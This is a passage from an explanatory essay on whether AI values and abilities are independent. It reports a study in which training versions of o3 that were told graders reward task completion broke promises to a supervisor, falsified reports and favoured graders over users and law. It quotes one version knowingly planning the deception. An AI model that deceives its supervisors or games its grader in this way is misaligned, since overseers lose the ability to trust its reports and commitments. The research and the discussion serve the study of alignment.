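Fine-tuning changes values after a model has acquired its abilities. Dung argues that reinforcement learning works with almost any reward, which suggests that values and abilities are also independent while a system is learning. A logistics company could reward its system for delivering parcels on time or for delivering them late, and it would get a skilled planner either way. Some rewards work poorly, for instance those that are too rare for a system to learn much from. But Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular final goals to learn certain abilities.

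The argument also applies to commercial language models, because developers use reinforcement learning on them after training them to predict text. But most of what these models know about people comes from the text prediction stage, and it is less clear what goals, if any, a system gets from that training.

Dung also assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal. A system rewarded for delivering parcels on time might instead learn to aim for a high score from the company's scoring software. The two goals lead to the same behavior until the software makes a mistake or somebody changes it.

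In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They studied versions from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

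| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also widened in a second test where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports. On trivial questions of coding style, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and even European law. Their preferences among those other authorities changed much less, so they had not just become more obedient to anyone in the documents. However, the trend was weak or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests, and the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked.

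In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a late version planned to make the promise and then break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It described the moral problem correctly but went ahead because it expected the grader to approve. A system that had moral knowledge but lacked the motive to act on it would behave this way.

Training that improved o3's reasoning therefore seems to have made its honesty depend more on what it expected to earn a reward. If better reasoning brought better values, one would expect the opposite. But the training also rewarded the model for satisfying graders, so the result does not show what better reasoning would do without that incentive. The result also complicates inferring a model's values from its conduct. Someone who saw only the late copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty, which kept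 their promise 91 percent of the time, could easily conclude that they valued honesty for its own sake.
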